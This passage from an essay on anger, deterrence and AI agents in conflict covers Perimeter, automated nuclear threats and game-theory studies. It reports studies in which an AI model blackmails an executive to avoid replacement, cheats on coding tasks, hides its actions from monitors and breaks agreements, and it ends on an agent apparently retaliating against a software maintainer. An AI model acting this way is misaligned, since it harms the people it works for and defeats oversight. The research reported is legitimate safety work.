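Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that militaries already use these systems to advise human strategists. In that role, an agent's lack of emotion may matter less than the aims of the people it works for. A government that wants revenge could give its agent much the same instruction that League and Dawson gave Red, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the agent might then plan the war better than an angry general would.

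It is unclear how faithfully models take on the attitudes people assign to them. When Lamparth and colleagues described all the members of a team as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the simulated teams' choices did not change significantly. But *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) found that instructions did affect how often two fictional countries fought when both wanted the same province. AI players led the countries. Some were told to put peace above everything, and others to put different national interests first. The study ran 20 games for each of three combinations of instructions. A leader's instructions may have more influence on a model that plays the leader directly than on one that has to simulate a whole team.

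An agent might still help an angry government by separating a passing mood from a lasting grievance. Suppose that two-thirds of A's value of 0.30 for fighting comes from a grievance its people have held for years, and the rest from an insult that morning. If the agent ignores the insult, A's minimum demand falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and a settlement becomes possible because B would concede up to 0.75. If the whole 0.30 comes from the old grievance and the agent represents it faithfully, A still demands at least 0.80 and no settlement is possible.

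## Making machine threats and promises credible without anger

Opponents will keep exploiting an agent they expect to give way, as they exploited GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games. Anger can protect people from this, because it makes them want to retaliate and others can often predict that they will. An agent without anger needs something else to make it carry out its threats, and its opponents need to know about it before they act. They might learn that a machine will retaliate whatever anyone decides, read the agent's code, or look at how it has treated others who broke agreements.

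### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1970s Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order a reply. They designed a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, explained how it worked, using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station can then act without further orders.
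2. Its instruments monitor communications with the general staff and look for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the line goes dead and they detect explosions, the station transmits a launch order to sites up to 600 miles away, where special rockets take off.
4. For about 30 minutes, these rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast a signal that fires the nuclear missiles directly, without their crews.

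On 13 November 1984, Soviet forces rehearsed relaying a launch order by rocket. The missile that received the order flew from Kazakhstan to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, but they looked like an ordinary test.

Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker could decide. In Blair's account, a small team carries out mechanical procedures and the machine does the rest. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, the journalist David Hoffman's page about his book, reports that Soviet leaders reconsidered full automation and left the decision to three duty officers. An account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* adds that the machine would shut down if the line to the general staff stayed open and no more signs of attack appeared for some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour. If the line was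 dead, whoever was on duty could launch, even a 25-year-old fresh from military academy.

If the officers could refuse to launch, Perimeter did not solve the credibility problem, though it gave survivors who wanted to retaliate a way to do so.

The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, and a threat that nobody has heard of can't deter anyone. The journalist Nicholas Thompson told KPBS (2009) that the United States had informed the Soviets about its own round-the-clock flights to deter them. Gizmodo's *Russia’s Doomsday Machine* reports his explanation that Perimeter was kept secret because it was there to calm the Soviet Union's own hotheads. A leader who has a few minutes to judge a warning may fire because he fears losing the chance. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to see whether the warning is false.

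Outsiders still disagree about what Russia's Perimeter system can do. In September 2026, three news organisations published an investigation of a command bunker under a mountain in the Urals. According to Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, the Russian military ordered enough steel for three Eiffel Towers for the site between 2018 and 2024. The exiled Kremlin critic Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reports that one of Perimeter's developers says the modernised system can launch without a final human decision. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, replies that Russia never deactivated the system and that nothing suggests the upgrade changed its basic principles. Podvig's reading seems safer, because the steel purchases don't show who makes the launch decision, and Russia might want its opponents to believe the developer's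 claim even if it is false.

A serious weakness of an automatic threat is that the opponent has to know that the machine exists, that someone has switched it on, what will set it off, and that nobody will cancel the launch. A test flight can show that the rockets work, but it reveals little about these other things.

### Do people believe automated nuclear threats?

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, avoided this difficulty by telling participants that the machine was on. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile or strike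 aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked in this way, and said whether Britain should take part in the attack.

| Participants | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Estimated chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
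| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation (strong opposition was 20%, against 10.9%) | More than 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% with automation, 38.5% without) | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference (28.2% with automation, 26.3% without) |

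Each member of the public saw only one of the two versions, while each MP saw both, in random order. The MPs' percentages come from *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper.

The first study may have exaggerated the effect through its wording. It told one group that Putin would make the final decision, which reminded them that he could change his mind, and told the other that a computer would decide instead of him. The second study left out both statements and people still found the automated threat more believable, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

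A threat gives people a reason to hold back only if holding back makes them safer, which was also the problem with Nixon's madman act. In the first study, automation raised the perceived danger of crossing the line by 12.3 points, but it raised the perceived danger of a mistaken launch by slightly more. On those figures, people had no more to gain from holding back when the computer was in control than when Putin was. The MPs' averages suggest the same, since crossing the line added about 12 points to the perceived risk under Putin and about 11 under the computer.

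Even so, the MPs and the first public sample were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can reason with a computer, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that the MPs may have thought a computer-controlled threat gave them a better excuse for backing down. If the second suggestion is right, automation deterred the MPs by making it easier to justify backing down, not by making the threat more believable.

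A leader may also be able to gain credibility simply by making a threat explicit. The MPs first read a scenario in which Putin gave a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, and on average they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent. An explicit threat under human control raised this to 38.5 per cent, and adding a computer hardly changed that estimate.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest". The effects might be smaller still in a real crisis, because intelligence agencies would find it very hard to confirm that such a system was running. States are unlikely to share its source code, in case an enemy finds a weakness, and a state that could gain from an automated threat could also gain by pretending to have made one. But a threat can deter even people who doubt it, especially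 when it involves nuclear weapons.

The threat in these experiments protected a conquest. Unlike anger, a machine will respond to whatever trigger its owner chooses, so an aggressor can use such a machine as easily as a victim can.

### Programs that read each other

An opponent may be able to learn more from an agent's code than from its owner's warnings. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player hands in a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose two players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. One player hands in this program:

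*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.*

If the other player hands in the same text, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If he hands in anything else, the first program cheats and he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing his program, even though they play only once. The programs fix the players' responses in advance, so the players don't need guilt to keep them honest or anger to make them retaliate. Each program only compares two texts, which avoids an endless loop of two programs predicting each other.

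Tennenholtz proved that programs can in this way support any outcome in which each player gets more than he could secure against an opponent trying to hurt him. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, so readable programs can help enforce unfair bargains as well as fair ones.

The opponent must be able to read the whole program and be sure that it, and nothing else, will choose the move. The simplest version cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so an extra space in one copy makes both programs cheat. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability, such as one in ten, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that move. A simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but with these odds the chain ends after an average of nine simulations. Two programs of this kind can cooperate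 even if different people wrote them.

Neither method works well for the neural networks behind today's language models. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Nobody writes a line of code that tells it when to cooperate, and researchers can't yet interpret the weights well enough to guarantee what it will do in a crisis.

Two governments could check that their networks had identical weights, but the same network behaves differently under different instructions, as GPT-5.2 did when its games had deadlines. The governments would have to compare all the networks' inputs as well, including secret intelligence. They could run each other's networks in simulated crises, but a network that could distinguish a simulation from a real crisis might cooperate only in the simulation. Handing over the weights would also help an opponent look for weaknesses.

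A better approach might be to let the network negotiate an agreement but have a short program, which both sides could read, carry out one part of it, such as paying a deposit to the victim of an attack. The opponent would need to check only that program, its inputs and the computer it runs on. This could work for money, but an army would still have to follow orders from people.

### Agents that punish broken agreements

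An opponent who can't read an agent's code may still learn from its past conduct. Kramár and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, using agents built at DeepMind, Google's AI company. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They can make agreements before each turn, but they all move at once and nothing forces them to keep their word.

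The agents in this study could agree on their moves for the coming turn, and did better than agents that couldn't. But agents that broke agreements whenever they would gain by it did better than honest ones. The researchers then tried two defences. Some agents refused to make further agreements with a player that had cheated them. Others also changed their aims and tried to make the cheat do worse. Both defences reduced the gains from cheating, the second more than the first.

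In the second defence, the cheat's success counts as a loss for the agent, much as it does for the angry person in Battigalli and colleagues' model. But the researchers built this response into the agents rather than having them learn it.

After training against the punishing agents, one agent kept more than 99.7 per cent of its agreements. It learned to break one occasionally late in the game, when it had a lot to gain and its victim could do little in return, and this gave it a slight advantage. Threats of later punishment are always weaker near the end of a relationship, which is also why Chupilkin's models fought so often when they knew how many periods remained.

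A record of punishment deters opponents only if they can see who broke an agreement and what happened to the offender. This is easy in the game Diplomacy, because players reveal every move at the end of each turn. Governments can hide violations or argue about what they agreed. The agent that learned when to cheat had many practice games, while a government facing a new AI system in its first crisis would have no record to study. Even a long record may be of little use if the owner has just replaced the system with a newer model.

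Punishing another agent sometimes leaves the punisher worse off, so an agent that is free to learn may learn to stop punishing. This is Schelling's problem again, and Kramár and colleagues recognise that it could gradually erode cooperation. Designers can prevent this by fixing the response in advance, but opponents then have to trust the designers not to change it.

Language models do not necessarily deter exploitation. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi et al., 2023) changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy so that players could score points by disbanding their forces. Agents built on the language models of the time achieved good results for the group as a whole, but other players could exploit them.

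### Proportion, forgiveness and false alarms

| What backs the threat | Is the response proportionate? | Can the offender earn forgiveness? | What happens after a false alarm? | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Often, though hatred is less restrained | Yes, by apologising or showing that the harm was an accident | The person may learn more and calm down | The person can |
| Perimeter | No, it fires a massive salvo | No | Nobody can recall the missiles | Perhaps the duty officers |
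| Program that compares texts | It has only one response | No | A trivial difference counts as betrayal | Nobody, once play starts |
| Diplomacy agents that punish | The designers set the strength | No, they treat the cheat as an enemy from then on | Rare, because every move is public | The designers, between games |

Anger does well in this comparison, mainly because it responds to new information. Engineers could build similar flexibility into a machine without making the threat much weaker. If two agents answer every blow with an equal one, a single mistaken attack starts an endless series of reprisals. If each lets a third of blows go unanswered, the mistake leads to two more blows on average. In the deterrence game, a two-thirds chance of retaliation is still well above the 4/9 needed to deter a deliberate attack.

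The same reasoning favours letting a person stop a launch. If an automatic system had a 1 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one such launch in 30 years would be 26 per cent. An officer who caught nine out of ten mistakes would reduce this to about 3 per cent. Even if he also refused a third of genuine orders, the challenger would still face a two-thirds chance of retaliation.

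Stanislav Petrov was in a similar position on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming missiles. He decided it was a false alarm and reported it as one. Perimeter, as Blair describes it, would not have launched on that signal alone, because it also needed evidence of nuclear explosions. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) reports a proposal by the American deterrence experts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin for an AI system that could respond before any weapon had exploded. Such a system would save time but remove the check that helps protect Perimeter against false warnings.

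Involving a person does not guarantee that he will use his judgement. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automatic fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards remembered other evidence that had not existed. An officer who has seen the machine give the right answer in a hundred drills may also trust it without other evidence.

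### Races to commit first

A threat that nobody can cancel is especially dangerous if both sides make one. Daniel Kokotajlo warned in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019) that agents might rush to commit before thinking about the consequences, because whoever commits first can leave the other to choose between giving way and disaster.

Fearon's bargaining model shows why each side would hurry to commit first. In the earlier example, both states prefer any share for A between 0.50 and 0.75 to war. Suppose A gets 0.74 if it commits first and 0.51 if B does, and they settle at the midpoint, 0.625, if neither commits. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they fight.

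| What A does | If B waits, A gets | If B rushes, A gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| Rushes | 0.74 | 0.625 − 0.125c |

Here c is the chance that both commit too close together for either to see the other's commitment in time. If they don't collide, each is equally likely to be first. Rushing is better for A whatever B does, as long as c is below 92 per cent, and the same is true for B. So two calm agents with no wish to fight could both rush into a 90 per cent chance of war. (The example assumes that war is only slightly worse than the worst settlement. A more destructive war would make both sides more cautious.)

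Software could commit itself within seconds of a dispute beginning, or even before, whereas an angry person usually does so only after someone has provoked him. Software could also gain by refusing to read the other side's messages, since the other side's commitments can't influence an agent that doesn't know about them. The railway company in Pinker's story got the same advantage from its short-sighted driver.

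Limiting how much a side can gain by committing first would slow the race to commit. If the first to commit can move the settlement only 0.025 in its favour, A gets 0.65 by committing first and 0.60 by committing second. When B rushes, A should now rush only if the chance of a collision is below 20 per cent. The agents could impose this limit by each refusing commitments that demand too much, whichever side commits first. But this refusal is also a commitment, and two agents with different ideas of a fair share could still end up fighting.

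Another solution is to let the programs read each other, so that each can make its demand depend on the other's. A program might demand 0.74 from an opponent that would accept it, but settle for 0.625 against one committed to the same compromise. This requires both sides to be willing to read before they commit, and a race to commit first discourages them from waiting to do so.

### Securing promises of peace

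The same tools can make promises credible. In the earlier example based on Fearon's two gunslingers, no settlement would hold, because A attacks if its share is less than 0.65 and B attacks if A's share is more than 0.60. Suppose each side deposits something worth 0.05 with a neutral third party, and a program that both can read will transfer the deposit of whichever side attacks. A will then keep the peace if its share is at least 0.60, and B will keep it if A's share is no more than 0.65, so they can settle anywhere in that range.

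In this example, the two deposits together must be worth at least 0.05, the gap between what A needs and what B will tolerate. Neither side has to threaten a massacre, and a mistake would cost money that the other side could return. The hardest part would be deciding who attacked first. Each state would want to choose the sensors and would have reason to tamper with them, because an attacker that framed the other side would gain the other's deposit instead of losing its own.

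A deposit is less useful when one state is growing stronger. Its weaker neighbour fears demands that may come many years later, so the rising state would have to lock up enough, for long enough, to make those demands unprofitable. The rising state must also be unable to take the deposit back by force. Money held in a distant country might meet that condition, but a computer on the rising state's own territory would not.

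Promises have one advantage over threats, because opponents can often watch an agent keep them. If a program releases a payment after each month in which inspectors find no violation, the other side soon has a record to judge it by. A threat that works leaves no such record, because the agent never has to carry it out.

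## How training can give AI agents counterparts of anger, fear and spite

Engineers can decide how a machine responds to a broken agreement, but a language model might also retaliate in ways that nobody designed. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people acting out of anger and fear, and may come to act the same way. Developers may also unintentionally encourage retaliation by rewarding a model for results that a retaliatory agent achieves more often.

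Either route could produce a functional counterpart of an emotion, meaning an internal state or disposition that affects behaviour as the emotion would. A model could have a counterpart of anger without feeling anything, and the counterpart would still matter, because anger leads to war through what it makes people do.

### Finding emotions inside a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model predicts better if it keeps track of who is angry. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, and where they haven't, the model may draw on what it has learned about people.

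Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their method had four steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each one.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which takes the form of long lists of numbers.
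3. For each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is that emotion's vector.
4. They removed from each vector the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

Researchers can then measure how strongly a vector is active while the model works. They can also add the vector to the model's activity, which is called steering, and see what changes.

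The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said that he felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The vector for "terrified" was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the rest of the message was the same and cheerful.

The vectors also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would turn an even chance of being chosen into 77 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. Steering with "hostile" therefore made the model tend to avoid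 an activity, which is quite different from making it want to attack someone.

### Blackmail, desperation and anger

A better test of anger puts the model in a situation where it can hurt someone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, describes an experiment in which the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair.

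Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Reducing the "nervous" vector also raised the rate, which suggests that something like fear had been restraining the model. The released version rarely blackmails.

A moderate dose of "anger" also led to more blackmail. A strong dose made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage, since a blackmailer has power only while the secret is kept. An angry person who wants to hurt someone more than he wants to get his way might do the same.

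A threat to expose the executive could have been more believable if he had known about this temper beforehand. But the model exposed him instead of threatening him, so he had no chance to avoid the harm by giving in. Alternatively, strong steering may disrupt a model's planning whichever vector researchers use. Steering just as strongly with an unrelated vector would help to rule this out.

*Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma 4 model, found effects in the same directions, with 100 trials in each condition:

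| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Calm added | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| Desperation added | 89% |
| Calm subtracted | 91% |

This doesn't prove that the vectors influence behaviour, although *Gemotions* presents it as proof. Even the gap between 82 and 91 per cent would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if steering did nothing. Gemma also blackmailed so often without steering that the rate had little room to rise.

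In a separate test, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating. Subtracting "calm" made it cheat more, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. If anger can be hidden in the same way, an agent could attack without first giving a warning that might deter anyone. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may teach it to hide them instead. Training away angry language might therefore leave the anger in place and make it harder to detect.

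### A grudge has to last

Anger can deter an attack only if it lasts until there is a chance to retaliate. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in Claude's activity. The emotion vectors mostly encode the emotion relevant to the words Claude is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and they may return to representing Claude's own when the story ends.

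The model can still retrieve an earlier offence from the conversation and compute the emotion again. In one experiment, a user said in one version that his marriage had been going well and in another that it had been going badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. A small difference in the "happy" vector persisted through the description of the party, and the difference was large again just before the model replied.

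A model's grudge therefore seems to depend on having a record of the offence. If someone betrays an agent on Monday and it starts afresh on Tuesday with no notes, it doesn't know it has anything to be angry about. In the earlier deterrence game, an agent that always retaliated when it had a record of the attack would deter a challenger only if the challenger thought the record had more than a 4/9 chance of reaching the agent. In Payne's nuclear simulation, the rules provided this kind of memory.

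A grudge kept in a file has some advantages over one kept in someone's head. Both sides could inspect the file, and the owner could delete an entry after an apology. But an opponent who could edit the file might delete the entry without apologising, or add a false one to turn the agent against somebody else.

### Emotions or situations?

The astrophysicist Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, doubts that the vectors represent emotions. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a vector built from stories about desperate people may represent being under pressure with few options. If so, steering a model with the vector would work only because the emotion and the situation usually occur together.

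Peiris draws on the report Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed, and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this satisfaction hard to explain as an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But people are often pleased with wrong proofs, because their satisfaction depends on how they appraise the situation.

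Peiris also finds it awkward that unpleasant emotions seem to restrain the model in some cases but not others. Vectors for negative emotions such as paranoia made the model less likely to take destructive actions, yet desperation came before cheating. This is no more puzzling than Lerner's finding that fear and anger, both unpleasant, push people's judgements of risk in opposite directions. Peiris can fairly reply that a theory allowing each emotion its own effect is hard to prove wrong.

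Her best evidence is that steering with "perfectionist", a personality trait, made the model stop and think before acting, just as steering with negative emotions did. So perhaps neither the trait nor the emotions are the real cause, and both make the model treat the situation as one that calls for care.

The difference between the two theories may matter little to someone facing the agent in a crisis. An agent that retaliates whenever it represents itself as the victim of a deliberate wrong has a counterpart of anger, whatever researchers call the representation. The difference matters more to developers who want to detect dangerous plans by monitoring the emotion vectors. In two other episodes, Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic reported a different kind of analysis for these, which finds recurring patterns in a model's activity without starting from a list of emotions,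 and it found patterns for concealment and avoiding suspicion. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in those episodes too. If they stayed flat, a model could plan to deceive someone, or perhaps to take revenge, while its emotional readings looked normal. She also suggests applying both methods to wargames.

### One betrayal and no forgiveness

Researchers can use games to test whether a model retaliates, without interfering with its internal activity. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, now an old model, play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that cheated in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round. Changing the names of the options, their order or the units of payment made no difference.

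GPT-4's cheating may have been the counterpart of a grudge, or it may have been a way to score more points. With the payoffs used earlier (3 points each for cooperating and 5 for cheating a cooperator), cheating a program that cooperates for nine rounds earns 45 points, while cooperating with it earns 27. GPT-4 cheated in every round when Akata and colleagues told it exactly what the program would do.

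But when GPT-4 was told only that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it cooperated again from the third round. This looks more like anger, because people forgive a harm more easily if they think it was an accident. A calculating player could do the same, though, if it thought the other player's first move was a mistake and expected its own cooperation to be returned.

Asking a model to be fair can make it less forgiving. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reports that two GPT players told to care about fairness cooperated nearly all the time. But after a partner cheated, a fair player cooperated in the next round only about 2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a selfish player did.

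Some early models were less harsh. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested newer models, partly against 13 fixed strategies, such as never forgiving a betrayal. It found that differences in cooperation persist across companies and generations of models.

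### Calculation that looks like a temper

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round. The models knew this probability in advance, but not which round would be the last. Changing the probability changed how much a player could gain from continuing to cooperate.

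The next table shows what a calculating player should do against a partner who punishes any betrayal for the rest of the match. (It ignores the limit of 30 rounds.)

| Chance of another round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from cheating | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

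Gemini's play roughly matched the calculated best strategy. When matches were likely to end immediately, it cheated almost everyone, including partners who had done it no harm. A player acting out of resentment would have spared those partners. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative when cooperation was least advantageous, and was eliminated from the tournament.

How players behave after a betrayal is more direct evidence of resentment. A resentful player should be less willing to cooperate after a partner has exploited it than after it has exploited the partner. Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded both, using matches with a 90 per cent chance of another round:

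| Model | Opponents | Cooperated after being exploited | Cooperated after exploiting the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mostly language models | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly language models | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly language models | 9% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly fixed strategies | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly fixed strategies | 3% | 20% |

The models showed little sign of resentment against other language models. Claude was about as likely to return to cooperation after being betrayed as after betraying the other player, and GPT-4o mini was more cooperative when it had been the victim. Gemini rarely returned to cooperation after being betrayed, but it was nearly as uncooperative after its own betrayals. Both GPT-4o mini and Gemini look more resentful against the fixed strategies, but some of those strategies were untrustworthy, so caution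 would explain the difference as well as anger does.

These were small models even in 2025, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Forgiveness does not seem to be a permanent trait of a company's models. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three in these tournaments, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 escalated readily in Payne's nuclear simulation.

### Outrage on behalf of strangers

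A model in these tournaments could gain points by retaliating. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) removed that motive by testing whether models would give up points to punish someone who had wronged a stranger. In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or in his own favour. An observer with 10 points could then reduce the divider's share to nothing in exchange for between 0 and 9 of them. The observers never met the same players twice, so they had nothing to gain by punishing.

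The researchers tested 1,017 people and four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. For each person, they ran a copy of every model and gave it that person's age, gender and personality scores. Before deciding, each person and each copy rated how pleasant or unpleasant their emotions were and how intense they were.

The models punished far more than people did. For o3-mini the odds of punishing were about 12 times those for a person, and for DeepSeek-R1 about 45 times. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models paid less attention to cost, and their punishment jumped as soon as the division moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. Negative emotion went with punishment more closely in three of the models than in people. (The exception, GPT-3.5, reported negative emotions even after fair divisions, and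 punished more when it cost more.)

An agent with these habits would be good at deterring small offences, since the losses it might suffer would hardly stop it from retaliating. But if it responds as severely to a slight offence as to a serious one, an opponent who has already committed a slight offence has no reason to avoid a serious one. Responding this way would also make a false alarm very harmful.

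To find out whether emotion caused the punishment, Liu and colleagues repeated the game without asking about emotions. Both the models and people punished less. Asking about emotions raised punishment more in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than in people. Researchers had previously changed models' choices by telling them that they were angry, or by asking them to imagine a snake before making an investment. Liu and colleagues regard their result as stronger evidence because nobody told the models what to feel.

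The result shows that asking about emotion changes behaviour, but not that the emotion existed before the question. A model that has just written a very negative rating is continuing a text in which an observer is outraged, and in human writing outraged observers tend to punish. A pattern like this, inherited from training text, would produce exactly this result, although Liu and colleagues say that their experiment rules out such patterns. One test would be to give a model a false record of its own rating. If it punished according to the false rating, the written rating would be causing the punishment.

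The models' neglect of the points they gave up to punish is also hard to interpret, because the points were worth a little money to the people but meant nothing to the models beyond what the instructions said. A model might be as careful as the people in Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment if punishing meant giving up something that training had taught it to pursue, such as finishing its task.

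### When training rewards spite

The second route to a hostile disposition does not depend on human writing. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as an intrinsic preference for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. This definition is broader than the one used so far, because the condition could be a past wrong, which would make the preference a desire for revenge.

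On their account, spite could come from human feedback during training, if the people who rate a model's answers favour excessive retribution or hostility to outsiders. It could also come from training in which agents compete and developers reward them only for doing better than their rivals.

Suppose that an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. Doing so lowers its reward by 1 if the reward is its own score, but raises it by 2 if the reward is its score minus the rival's, so in the second case training will encourage the act. If there are several rivals and the reward is the agent's score minus their average, the incentive weakens as their number grows, because hurting one of them lowers the average by less. The agent gains 0.5 with two rivals, breaks even with three and loses 0.7 with ten. Spite should therefore be most likely to emerge from contests between two agents, or from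 any contest in which only first place counts.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments show the effect of relative rewards, though they selected among finished models rather than training them. Strategies multiplied if they scored above the average. With a 25 per cent chance of another round, Gemini and GPT-4o mini averaged almost the same score per move (2.21 and 2.17), but Gemini took over most of the population and GPT-4o mini died out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* deals with the problem of relative rewards in tournaments between submitted programs, where the organisers must decide how to reward entrants.

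Training could also favour revenge without any contest for rank. For example, an agent might meet the same partner for ten rounds and lose 3 points each time the partner exploits it. The agent can give up 1 point to retaliate, after which the partner stops exploiting it for the rest of the match. Retaliating in the first round prevents the loss of 27 points, but retaliating in the last round prevents no further loss.

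An agent that retaliates only when it benefits from doing so would do best, but one that always retaliates would do nearly as well. If matches in training rarely reach a last round, training will favour the first agent very little over the second. The two would behave differently in use, for example after an attack that left nothing to protect, when only the second would retaliate. McCullough and colleagues give much the same explanation for why people take revenge even when it deters nobody.

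If partners change every round, however, the agent loses 1 point each time and somebody else gets the benefit. Training should then remove the habit, unless new partners can see how the agent treated earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues worried about this with their Diplomacy agents.

Researchers could test directly whether relative rewards produce spite by training copies of one model in the same game, rewarding some for their own score and others for their lead over a rival. They would then let each copy give up points to harm a stranger it would never meet again. If only the second group did so, the relative rewards would have produced the spite. The Diplomacy study doesn't settle this, because its designers built the punishment into the agents.

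Ordinary assistant training may instead weaken these counterparts. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's later training had made vectors for intense emotions, including spite, less active, and vectors for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active. This result comes from only one company's model, and its developers wanted a polite assistant. A government training an agent to win wargames would reward different behaviour. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference*, a post about conflict between very capable future systems, recommends choosing training environments that don't select for preferences such as spite.

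### The agent and the maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent appeared to take revenge on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on software called OpenClaw, had submitted a change that it said would make the code faster. Shambaugh rejected it. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that poor contributions from coding agents had been straining the maintainers, and that they now required a human who understood the code to be involved.

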